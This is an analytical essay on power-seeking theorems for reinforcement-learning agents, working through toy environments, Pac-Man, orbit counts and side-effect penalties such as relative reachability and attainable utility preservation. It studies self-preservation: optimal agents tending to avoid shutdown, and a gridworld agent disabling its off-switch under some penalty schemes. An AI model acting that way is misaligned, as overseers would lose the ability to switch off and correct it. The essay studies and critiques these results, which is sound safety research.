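The original Dock, where the robot had to cross the Corridor, is a fork with a delay. In the same notation, Off is z and the Corridor is m, but the robot can't stay at m and must go on to one of two terminal states, x (the Kitchen) or y (the Lab). Going out was optimal there with probability 1/2 + γ/6, the same as in the four-state fork. Turner breaks this result down by plan, giving (3 − γ)/6 for the plan that ends at once and (3 + γ)/12 for each of the two longer ones.

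Under uniform rewards, then, the two environments look equally favourable to keeping options open. They come apart when the rewards of a single reward function change places. Take the rewards 0, 0, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 and assign them to the Dock's five states in every possible way. Because two of the rewards are equal, there are 60 different assignments. At γ = 1/2, powering down is best when

Z > ½M + ½ · max(X, Y)

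where X and Y are the rewards of the two rooms. In the limit as γ approaches 1, it is best when Z > max(X, Y).

| Reward of Off | Assignments | Powering down is best at γ = 1/2 | Powering down is best as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 32 | 20 |

The second row shows how the Corridor affects the count. If Off has a reward of 0.99, the highest value going out can have at γ = 1/2 is the average of 0.9 and 1, which is 0.95, so powering down is better in all 12 assignments, including those in which one of the rooms has a reward of 1. In the third row, going out is better than a reward of 0.9 only if the Corridor and one of the rooms have the two highest rewards, which happens in 4 of the 12 assignments.

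At γ = 1/2, powering down, the action that closes off options, is better in 32 cases and going out is better in 28, so "most reward functions favour going out" is false in the sense that the theorems use. The same is true without equal zeros. If the rewards are 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1, powering down is better in 70 of the 120 assignments.

These counts don't contradict the probability of 7/12 that uniform rewards give at γ = 1/2. That figure averages over all orbits, and going out does better over most of the probability weight. But a claim about every orbit fails if going out does worse in even one. The orbits where it does worse here have several rewards close to the highest and at least one far below, so a plan that has to collect two rewards is likely to include a bad one.

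POWER does not reflect the reversal. For a single reward function, the POWER of Off is Z and the POWER of the Corridor is max(X, Y), whatever the discount rate. The Corridor therefore has more POWER than Off in 40 of the 60 assignments, even at γ = 1/2, where going out is the better action in only 28.

The four-state fork avoids this problem because the agent can stay at m. If going to z is best, then Z is higher than M. Swapping those two rewards makes m best, because the agent can then enter m and collect the higher reward for ever. The same swap turns every reward function that favours z into one that favours m. When the rewards 0, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 are distributed over the four states at γ = 1/2, 12 of the arrangements favour m and 12 favour z.

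No single swap does this at the Dock. Suppose Off has a reward of 1, the Corridor 0.9 and both rooms 0. Powering down is best, and it remains best after the rewards of Off and the Corridor are swapped, because the robot can't stay in the Corridor to keep collecting the 1. Swapping the rewards of Off and the Kitchen fails for other reward functions. If Off has a reward of 0.9, the Corridor 0 and the Kitchen 0.99, powering down is best at γ = 1/2 both before and after the swap.

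The theorem's formal condition compares visit distributions, which record when the agent arrives as well as where. Under this condition, "stay in Off from the next step onwards" has no copy among the futures that begin in the Corridor. At γ = 1/2, counting from the next step, the robot makes two discounted visits to Off if it powers down and only one to the Kitchen if it goes out. Thorstad paraphrases the theorem in terms of regions, and the region beyond the Corridor seems to contain a copy of Off because the Kitchen is also a terminal state.

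Adding a matching delay before Off confirms that timing is the cause. Suppose powering down puts the robot in a state called Closing for one step before it reaches Off. Relabelling Closing as the Corridor and Off as the Kitchen now turns the only future after powering down into one of the two futures after going out. The theorem applies again, so going out does at least as well in every orbit at every discount rate, even though the robot has no more rooms than before.

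Making the robot more farsighted also restores the lead for going out, but in jumps. For the rewards 0, 0, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, powering down wins the same 32 of the 60 cases at every γ strictly between 0.1 and 0.9. Just above 0.9, going out leads by 34 to 26, and above 0.99 it leads by 40 to 20, its final margin. If the rewards were bunched closer to 1, restoring the lead would require a higher γ.

For any one reward function, the optimal policy stops changing once the discount rate γ is high enough, a result that Turner credits to the mathematician David Blackwell. But no single threshold below 1 works for all reward functions. Turner gives a four-state environment in which, for any chosen γ, some reward function's optimal policy still changes at a higher γ. One path gives slightly less reward but gives it sooner, and the agent switches away from it only at that higher γ.

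## Pac-Man and shutdown: the theorem for agents that weigh only the long run

At the Dock, the theorem about copies failed because the Corridor makes the robot reach the Kitchen one step later than it would reach Off. For an agent that cares only about the long run, a delay of one step or a thousand makes no difference. Turner and colleagues admit that their results for all discount rates require symmetries that are hard to satisfy, but they prove further results for γ = 1 under much weaker conditions.

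### What is left of a plan at γ = 1

A plan's discounted visits sum to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying them by 1 − γ gives shares that sum to 1. If the robot goes out and enters the Kitchen, the shares are:

| γ | Dock | Corridor | Off | Kitchen | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.9801 | 0 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

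The last row is the plan's recurrent state distribution, the share of time the robot spends in each state in the long run. An agent that alternates forever between two states spends half its time in each. A policy is average-optimal if its recurrent state distribution gives the highest average reward, regardless of what the agent collects before it settles into that distribution.

From the Dock there are three such distributions, which put all their weight on Off, the Kitchen and the Lab respectively. The Corridor no longer matters, because none of them gives it any weight. Swapping the labels of Off and the Kitchen turns the first distribution into the second, so the futures after going out now contain a copy of the future after powering down.

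POWER simplifies in the same way at γ = 1, where the POWER of a state is the best long-run average reward the agent can get from there, averaged over reward functions. A forced wait pulls POWER towards the average reward at lower discount rates, but has no effect at γ = 1.

### The theorem and its corollary

Write RSD(s) for the set of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from state s, and let D and D′ be two parts of that set. Write P(D, average) for the probability that some average-optimal policy ends up with a distribution in D. For a single known reward function, this is either 0 or 1. Theorem 6.13 of Turner and colleagues has two conditions:

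- D contains a copy of D′.
- The distributions in D and D′ share no states with the remaining distributions in RSD(s), leaving aside any that are never the single best choice.

If both hold, then for most reward functions

P(D, average) ≥ P(D′, average)

The reverse claim about "most" is false if D also contains a distribution that the copy does not match and that is the single best choice for some reward function.

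The theorem fails without the second condition. Suppose the robot can power down, enter the Kitchen directly, or take a lift that stops at the Kitchen or the Lab with equal probability. Wherever it ends up, it can't leave. "All Off" and "all Kitchen" are copies of each other, so without the condition the theorem would imply that they are equally likely to be optimal under independent uniform rewards. But powering down is optimal with probability 5/12, entering the Kitchen with probability 4/12, and taking the lift with probability 3/12. The lift beats the Kitchen whenever the Lab has the higher reward of the two rooms, but it beats Off only when the average reward of the two rooms is higher than Off's reward. Swapping Off and the Kitchen changes the lift's value, and the proof requires everything outside the comparison to stay fixed.

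Corollary 6.14 avoids the problem by comparing one state with everything else. Suppose that from s the agent can make sure of staying for ever in state x, or in some other state x′. Write eₓ for the distribution that spends all its time in x. Then for most reward functions

P(RSD(s) without eₓ, average) ≥ P(eₓ, average)

The proof exchanges the rewards of x and x′, the same kind of swap used in the three-outcome version of Pac-Man. The reverse claim is false if there is a third state where the agent can stay.

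### Pac-Man without its score

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to a position in Pac-Man with a ghost just to the player's left. If the player goes left, the ghost kills it and the game enters a "game over" state and stays there. If the player goes in another direction, it can reach thousands of different recurrent state distributions. The corollary therefore implies that for most reward functions, average-optimal policies do not go left.

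This argument keeps the game's dynamics (the maze, the ghosts and the rule that contact with a ghost is fatal) but not its scoring. It considers every reward function, meaning every way of assigning numbers to the game's states, and as Turner and colleagues point out, most of them look nothing like the original scoring.

The original scoring is a poor fit for the corollary. A single maze has a fixed number of pellets, and each gives reward only once, so the player's long-run average reward is zero whatever it does. Every policy is therefore average-optimal, including going left into the ghost. By contrast, a player with γ slightly below 1 would still do better by eating pellets.

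The result concerns only immediate death, and a player that avoids this ghost may still die later. In Turner and colleagues' version, a "game over" state shows the final configuration of the maze, so being killed later, somewhere else, is a different terminal state. These later deaths are among the outcomes that going left rules out, and a player that survives this move may be heading for one that its reward function rates highly.

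### Three-quarters of every orbit

"Most" means only at least half, which is a weak guarantee when one end state is compared with thousands. Turner and colleagues asked whether more copies would strengthen the guarantee, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do. If D contains n copies of D′ and the condition on shared states holds, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions strictly favour D as strictly favour D′. When D′ is a single shutdown state, each of the other states where the agent can stay counts as one copy.

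| Other states where the agent can stay | Guaranteed share of each orbit for which avoiding shutdown is average-optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 |
| 999 | 999/1,000 |

The Dock, in the second row, has a count of 80 out of 120 in the long-run limit, which exactly meets the guarantee. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die at once. By this count, that would require 999,999 other ends, and the modeller would have to represent immediate death by one state rather than many.

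The third row is the paper's own example, a toy environment with eight states. From the start, the agent can go up to a terminal state that represents shutdown, or it can go left or right. On the left, it can stay in one state, which has a neighbouring state that always leads back to it. On the right, it can stay in either of two neighbouring states. So the agent can stay in four states, three of which are not shutdown.

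The orbit of a reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other seven has eight members. For one member, the agent must shut down to be average-optimal, and for four it must avoid shutdown. The other three put the reward on the start or on a state that the agent only passes through, so both choices are average-optimal. Avoiding shutdown is therefore average-optimal for seven of the eight, which is above the guaranteed three-quarters.

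With independent uniform rewards, the probability of being optimal in the long run is 47% for going right, 29% for going left and 24% for shutdown. Shutdown falls slightly below a quarter because the agent can also alternate between the two states on the left, an option that the bound ignores. Going right is the most likely to be optimal, but some other choice is better more than half the time. Turner's dissertation warns of this with an example in which one action is more likely to be optimal than any other, but with a probability of only 2/5. "Most reward functions favour right over left" compares only two options, so it doesn't mean that going right is the best choice overall for most reward functions.

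The theorem guarantees only whole-number factors. With two shutdown states and three others, the proved factor is 1, even though the ratio of the counts is 3/2. Turner and Tadepalli leave the general fractional version as a conjecture.

### From where the agent ends up to what it does

The theorem is about where the agent ends up, not how it gets there. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle for ever in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to stay there, but they may well pass through it on the way to somewhere else.

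An agent can't leave a terminal state, so if average-optimal policies tend not to end up in one, they must also tend not to enter it. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state and conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid it. This conclusion requires the model to include an action that avoids shutdown. If the designers can switch the agent off whatever it does, all its actions lead to the same outcome, and the corollary doesn't favour any of them.

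For choices that don't involve shutdown, the theorem ranks two actions when they form a fork, meaning that they lead to non-overlapping sets of long-run distributions and one set contains a copy of the other. Suppose a robot must choose between two wings of a building, and the door locks behind it. The east wing has one room and the west wing has two, all with the same layout. Anything the robot could do forever in the east room has a counterpart in each west room. The west wing therefore contains two copies of the east wing's long-run options, and at least two-thirds of every orbit make going west average-optimal.

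The ranking can fail if the two sets overlap. In Turner and colleagues' detour example, both moves can lead to some of the same ends, and the move towards more POWER is optimal only a third of the time.

Randomness can also prevent an exact copy. If one wing's lift takes the robot to its two rooms with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other wing's does so with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, no relabelling makes the two distributions match. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to meet, and leave sets that are "almost similar" to future work.

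### How close to 1 is close enough

A discounting agent has γ below 1, so these results matter for it only if they carry over to values slightly below 1. The results about POWER do, because Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ all the way up to 1. If one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it still does at every γ close enough to 1. They had no matching result for optimality and left that question open.

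A result that holds at γ = 1 can fail at values of γ arbitrarily close to 1. For example, lengthening the Corridor to two states gives an environment with six states. One orbit then contains six reward functions, each giving one state a reward of 0 and the other five a reward of 1. For every γ between 0 and 1, powering down is strictly better if the 0 is on either Corridor state, going out is strictly better if it is on Off, and the other three cases are ties. Powering down is therefore better for two of the reward functions and going out for only one, however close γ is to 1. At γ = 1, the Corridor rewards no longer count, so going out is better in one case and the other five are ties.

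This reversal depends on exact ties in long-run reward, where the Corridor determines which choice is optimal. Without such ties, a permanent difference in reward outweighs any finite number of steps on the way when γ is high enough. Turner's dissertation makes this precise with Blackwell-optimal policies, which stay optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1. For almost all reward functions, and for every member of almost all orbits, the Blackwell-optimal and average-optimal criteria give the same optimality probabilities. "Almost all" allows for exceptions like the six-state example, which together have zero volume in the space of reward functions. Turner also proves that for continuous reward distributions, optimality probability is continuous in γ up to 1, so an optimality probability that is strictly higher than another at γ = 1 is also higher at γ slightly below 1.

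A reward function's "Blackwell discount factor", a term from *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), is the discount rate beyond which its optimal policies stop changing. Long delays can push it very close to 1. Suppose Off has a reward of 0.9 and the best room has a reward of 1, but the robot must cross ℓ unrewarded states to reach it. Going out is better only if γ^ℓ exceeds 0.9.

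| Unrewarded states on the way | γ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.9895 |
| 100 | 0.99895 |
| 1,000 | 0.999895 |

A game whose endings are thousands of moves away may therefore need a discount rate much closer to 1 than 0.99 is before the long-run count describes the optimal first move.

### Shutdown is a theorem, resources are a conjecture

Turner and colleagues warn, based on the corollary, that if designers hope to deactivate a misbehaving agent that maximises average reward, the agent would generally prevent them, "if physically possible". But the proof covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, whereas most real tasks are partly observable and learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise, but the proof does not establish this or show how trained agents choose.

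They only conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Turner argues informally that an agent with $1,000,000 and two years should be able to reach far more terminal states than one with $1,000 and two months, and that an agent with access to nearly all resources should be able to reach still more. Because resources are finite and people want them for other purposes, he speculates that optimal behaviour would tend to conflict with human interests.

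Part of this argument follows from the theorem. A larger set of terminal states always contains a copy of a smaller one, so if more ends require the million dollars than can be reached without it, and no other ends interfere, then most reward functions favour the ends that require it. The argument's description of the world remains unproved. The agent must be able to count on getting the money, because the theorem compares ends that the agent can bring about, and a risky attempt at a fortune leads to a mixture of ends instead. The ends that require the money must also outnumber those that don't in whatever set of states the modeller has chosen.

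Showing that seeking POWER harms others requires a further argument, because the theorem involves only one agent. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents.

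## Reversible moves, a broken vase and a dam

The moves that matter at the Dock and in Pac-Man are permanent. If the robot could quickly undo every move, all places would offer nearly the same futures, and a farsighted robot would have almost as much POWER in one place as in another. Turner and colleagues prove this for neighbouring states in their Proposition 5.5. Suppose that all rewards lie between b and c, and that the agent can get from state s to state s′, and from s′ to s, in one step with certainty. Then

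|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1, the two states can differ by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

The proof is short. An agent at s′ can always go to s. On arrival it collects the reward of s, which is at worst b and has weight 1 − γ, and from then on it has whatever POWER s offers:

POWER(s′, γ) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ · POWER(s, γ)

POWER never exceeds c, so the POWER of s′ is at most (c − b)(1 − γ) below that of s. Swapping s and s′ gives the bound in the other direction.

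Each half of the argument uses only one of the two moves. If the agent can go from s′ to s but not back, s can have at most (c − b)(1 − γ) more POWER than s′, but it may have far less. A farsighted agent therefore can't gain much POWER in a single deterministic step, though it can lose a lot. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the Dock has POWER 3/4, the expected maximum of three uniform draws, because the agent can reach all three terminal states from there. Going out lowers this to 2/3 and powering down lowers it to 1/2, so going out "seeks more POWER" than powering down even though both actions reduce it.

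### Three rooms with open doors

Suppose the Corridor has a door to the Kitchen and another to the Lab, both doors open from either side, and the robot can stay in any of the three rooms. Rewards are independent uniform draws from 0 to 1, as before.

From the Corridor, the robot can be in the best of the three rooms by the next step, so the Corridor has POWER 3/4 at every γ. No state here could have more, because Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER never exceeds the average of the highest reward in the environment. From the Kitchen, the robot needs two steps to reach the Lab. Its best plan is worth the higher of K and (1 − γ)C + γ · max(C, L), where K, C and L are the rewards of the Kitchen, the Corridor and the Lab. Averaging this over all draws gives the Kitchen a POWER of (16 + γ + γ²)/24.

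| γ | POWER of the Corridor | POWER of the Kitchen | Difference | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.052 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The first row shows that position still matters to a short-sighted agent. The Corridor has an advantage because it is next to both other rooms, while the Kitchen is next to only one. No door ever locks, so this advantage comes entirely from travel time. For the same reason, the bound weakens with distance. For two states k steps apart, repeating the argument gives (c − b)(1 − γᵏ), which is 0.63 for rewards between 0 and 1 when γ = 0.99 and k = 100. Such an agent can lose a good deal of POWER by making a move that takes a hundred steps to undo.

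For an agent that weighs only the long run, travel time drops out. The robot can bring about the same recurrent state distributions from every room. Theorem 6.13, the result behind the Pac-Man argument, still applies to where the robot settles: it can stay in three rooms, so for at least two-thirds of every orbit it is average-optimal to settle somewhere other than the Kitchen. But the theorem no longer favours any first step. A robot in the Kitchen could waste one step there, or a thousand, and then leave and earn the same long-run average. To rank two first steps, the theorem needs them to lead to sets of long-run distributions that don't overlap, and here both lead to the same set. (In Turner and colleagues' formal definitions, a policy repeats its action whenever the agent is in the same state, so "stay in the Kitchen" means staying for ever. That is a choice of where to settle, not of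 what to do first.)

When γ is below 1, the first step matters again, because a robot that would rather be elsewhere should leave at once. The comparison between staying in the Kitchen and leaving it is the same as the one between z and m in the four-state fork, with the Corridor as m and the Lab as n. Leaving is therefore optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6, the same as when the choice was permanent.

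Locking the doors changes how much reward a mistake loses, but not this count. A robot that wastes a step in the Kitchen loses some reward on that step, which has a weight of only 1 − γ, whereas a robot that wrongly enters z can never reach m or n again. Optimality probability ignores the size of these losses but POWER includes it, so the gap in POWER between m and z is 1/6 at every γ, while the gap between the Corridor and the Kitchen shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

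### The vase

Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. The robot can't repair a broken vase, so breaking it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. They write that their theorem on keeping options open suggests optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. The idea is that if we relabel "broken" as "intact", whatever the robot could do around the shards becomes something it could do around the vase, and while the vase is intact, the robot can also break it later.

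This tendency can be weak. In a minimal model, the robot either breaks the vase or steps around it, and if it steps around it, it can then leave the vase alone forever or break it later. This is the fork in which m's exit leads to z, so stepping around the vase gives the robot more POWER but is optimal with probability only 1/2. An even split still counts as "most", but it gives little assurance that the robot will leave the vase intact.

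The tendency is stronger if the robot can settle in more states with the vase intact than with it broken. Suppose the robot can leave the intact vase in any of nine places, but breaking it always leads to the same state. In the long-run count, at least nine-tenths of every orbit favours keeping the vase intact. If the modeller instead gave each of the many possible arrangements of shards its own state, and the robot could choose among them, the count could favour breaking the vase, just as it could favour losing in *Montezuma's Revenge* if the game had separate "game over" screens.

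### Penalties for closing off options

Even if most reward functions favour leaving the vase intact, the one in use may still favour breaking it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that must get from A to B as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The designer didn't think to mention the vase, so the agent breaks it to save time. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a general way to discourage such side effects without listing every object the agent should leave alone.

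An outright ban on irreversible actions would be too strict. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, however much the designer wants the omelette. They instead subtract a penalty from the task reward:

r(s, a) − β · d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is a comparison state, such as the one the agent would be in if it had done nothing. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and d measures how far the current state departs from the baseline. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few steps saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

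For d they propose relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γᵣ is a discount rate for travel. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Then

d(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all n states x. In words, d is the average loss of reachability, with gains counted as zero.

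With γᵣ = 1 in a deterministic environment, d is the share of states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach now. Suppose our robot can also wait at the Dock, and waiting is the baseline. Powering down makes four of the five states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.8. Going out makes two unreachable, so the penalty is 0.4. In the three rooms with open doors, every move has a penalty of 0. If γᵣ is 0.9, moving from the Corridor to the Kitchen puts the Corridor and the Lab one step further away, so the penalty is (0.1 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.06.

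Because relative reachability sums over states, its penalty grows with the damage. A simpler measure, based only on how easily the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid where the agent must move a box to reach its goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push the box sideways. The sideways push is also strictly irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. The simpler measure therefore penalised both pushes equally, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

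Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the value, under the i-th auxiliary function, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and ∅ for doing nothing. Then

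PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. λ plays the role of β. The reasoning is that the designers may have specified the wrong reward and may want to correct it later. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if that goal isn't among the auxiliary rewards.

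AUP was built to limit side effects, but its penalty is closely related to POWER, which also averages attainable value over reward functions. The size of an average change can't exceed the average size of the changes, so an action with a small AUP penalty can only slightly raise or lower the average attainable value over the auxiliary set.

Relative reachability ignores increases, and *Conservative Agency* explains why AUP penalises them. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, avoiding shutdown raises its ability to pursue almost every goal compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it. In one of the paper's five gridworlds, the agent can disable an off-switch within the first two steps to keep working. AUP with 30 randomly generated auxiliary functions left the switch alone, but relative reachability and a variant of AUP that penalised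 only decreases both disabled it.

The version of AUP that did not disable the switch had to look several steps ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch at the first step is worth 250. Doing nothing at that step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second, so the one-step penalty is only 1. If the agent instead compares disabling the switch and then doing nothing for nine steps with doing nothing for all ten, the penalty is large because the second path ends in shutdown.

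AUP passed all five tests, and relative reachability failed two. In the other failure, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put the vase back. Relative reachability used a baseline in which the agent had never acted and the vase broke, so the agent kept incurring a penalty for as long as the vase stayed whole. *Conservative Agency* attributes both failures to the choice of baseline and the focus on decreases, not to the use of reachability. Krakovna and colleagues support the point about the baseline. When they changed it to what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, relative reachability no longer led the agent to put the vase back.

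Both methods still require judgment. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising increases can also prevent desirable change. Doing nothing is also not always a safe baseline. In a car on a winding road, it leads to a crash, so the agent would incur no penalty for damage that the crash would have caused anyway. AUP is also sensitive to λ. In the gridworlds where reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent never reaches it if λ is above 1, because ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero. Turner reports in his dissertation that AUP also works in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and adjusts λ automatically to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

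### The dam

The dissertation also treats side effects as a game in which the AI doesn't know its objective at first and a human communicates it later. Until then, the AI does best by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives. Almost fifty years earlier, economists had studied a similar problem, in which a public authority must decide whether to develop a piece of wilderness before knowing what the wilderness is worth. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry showed that waiting can be best even when the development looks worthwhile on average.

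Suppose an authority can build a dam in a valley now or decide next period. Building now adds 0.3 in the first period. In the second period, a dam is worth 2, and the untouched valley is worth either 0 or 3 with equal probability, so 1.5 on average. If the dam is permanent, building now is worth 0.3 + 2 = 2.3.

If the authority will learn the valley's value before the second period, waiting is worth more. It will build if the valley is worth 0 and preserve it if the valley is worth 3, which gives ½ · 2 + ½ · 3 = 2.5. If it will learn nothing, waiting is worth only 2, because it will have to decide using the averages and will build anyway. If it will learn the value and can remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, building now is worth 0.3 + 2.5 = 2.8.

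| Dam | Valley's value | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Learned before the second choice | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Permanent | Not learned in time | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Freely removable | Learned before the second choice | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Freely removable | Not learned in time | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Waiting is better only in the first row, where the dam is permanent and the authority learns something in time to use it. Permanence can be a matter of degree. If removing the dam costs x, with x below 1, building now is worth 2.8 − x/2, so waiting is better when x is above 0.6.

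Economists call the gain from learning, here 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that this is the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open, and that it is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion. A planner who replaces the valley's uncertain value with its average ignores this gain.

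Fisher also argued that this quantity equals the option value that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had defined for business investments. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that the two can differ, as they do here. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the value of the best plan when the authority can postpone and learn, minus the value of the best plan when it must build now or never. Here that is 2.5 − 2.3 = 0.2. Learning is worth 0.5 to an authority that waits, but by waiting it gives up the 0.3 it would have gained by building now.

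The argument also depends on where the information comes from. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assume it arrives with time, whether or not anybody develops the land. *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* (Charlier, 1997) shows that the reason to hold back can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. Its example is the release of genetically modified organisms. If the authority could learn the valley's value only by building a permanent dam, waiting would be worth 2 again and the authority should build.

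### Whose uncertainty?

POWER involves the same calculation as the dam. A robot in the Corridor at the original Dock, where the doors lock behind it, can expect 2/3 if it knows the two rooms' rewards when it chooses, and 1/2 if it doesn't. The difference of 1/6 has the same form as the quasi-option value: the expected value of the best option minus the highest expected value of any single option.

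But the probabilities describe different people's uncertainty. The authority doesn't know its own payoffs, and it waits because it expects to learn them. In the power-seeking theorems, the agent knows its reward function from the start. The distribution over reward functions, or the count over an orbit, represents an observer's uncertainty about which one the agent has.

With the same numbers, the best choice depends on whether the authority knows what the valley is worth. Suppose it does, and only an outside observer doesn't. If the value is 0, the authority builds now, because building now is worth 2.3 and waiting is worth 2. If the value is 3, it preserves the valley, because 3 is more than 2.3. To the observer, each choice is optimal with probability 1/2. An authority that doesn't know the value should wait, whatever the valley turns out to be worth, because waiting is worth 2.5 on average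 and building now is worth 2.3.

Thorstad's objection that orbit counts give an agent no motive doesn't apply to an authority that is unsure of its payoffs. The authority has a reason to keep the choice open because either value of the valley could be the true one.

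## Two ways of redescribing the states: an action log and Dreamland

The count over an orbit depends on which situations the modeller treats as separate states, as with the "game over" screens in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Two critics change the result by redescribing the states. The online commenter ofer adds a record of past actions to every state, which removes the advantage of staying on. Thorstad replaces shutdown with a large set of harmless states, and most reward functions then favour going to those states.

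### A robot that keeps a log

Turner quotes ofer's objection in his essay *MDPs are not subjective*. In ofer's example, a student blogs about every action they take, and the modeller includes the blog's text in the state. Nobody reads the blog, and it affects nothing else. But two different sequences of actions can no longer lead to the same state, so the graph of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. So ofer concludes that all states have the same POWER if their rewards are drawn independently from one distribution.

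The Dock is small enough to check this by hand. Suppose the robot has two buttons, A and B, and presses one at each of two steps. At the Dock, A powers it down and B sends it to the Corridor. In the Corridor, A leads to the Kitchen and B to the Lab. In Off the buttons do nothing, but the robot still presses one because an agent in an MDP takes some action at every step. Nothing changes after the second press.

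| Presses | Final state without a log | Final state with a log |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | Off | Off, AA |
| A, B | Off | Off, AB |
| B, A | Kitchen | Kitchen, BA |
| B, B | Lab | Lab, BB |

Without the log, one final state lies beyond A and two lie beyond B, whereas the log puts two beyond each. Under independent uniform rewards, a robot that has just powered down now has POWER 2/3, the same as in the Corridor, because it can choose between two final states with separate rewards. Swapping the labels of the two middle states, and of the final states beyond them, turns each branch into the other. The two first presses therefore tie in every orbit, and the probability that going out is optimal falls from 1/2 + γ/6 to 1/2 at every discount rate.

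Strictly, only states at the same distance from the start have equal POWER here. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the final states have POWER 1/2, the middle states 2/3, and the Dock 4/5. For all states to have equal POWER, the log would have to grow forever, which would take infinitely many states, and the theorems would not apply. But the two moves out of the Dock lead to states at the same distance from the start, so they still lead to equal POWER.

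The theorem implies this tie, since each branch contains a copy of the other, so the tie is not a counterexample. The log does undermine a looser inference, from "this robot can be shut down" to "most reward functions favour staying on".

The two counts differ because they cover different reward functions. Without a log, Off has one reward, whichever button the robot pressed last. Suppose the rewards are 0.6 for Off, 0.8 for the Kitchen and 0.3 for the Lab. With a log, there are four final states, and we can assign them the rewards 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 in 12 ways. In the long run, A is the better first press in six of these and B in the other six. Only two of the 12 give Off the same reward whatever the log contains, and in both, going out is better. In the other ten, the reward for being off depends on which dead button the robot pressed last.

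An observer could give some credence to both kinds of reward function. If the reward ignores the log with probability w, and all the draws are uniform as before, going out is optimal with probability 1/2 + wγ/6. An observer who is sure that nobody would reward dead buttons sets w = 1 and gets the original answer.

### Rewards on histories

A reward on a logged state is a reward on a history, meaning the whole sequence of what the agent has seen and done. It can therefore be 1 when the agent reaches the Kitchen by one route and 0 when it arrives by another. Ordinary state rewards are much more restricted, because they assign the Kitchen the same reward on every visit.

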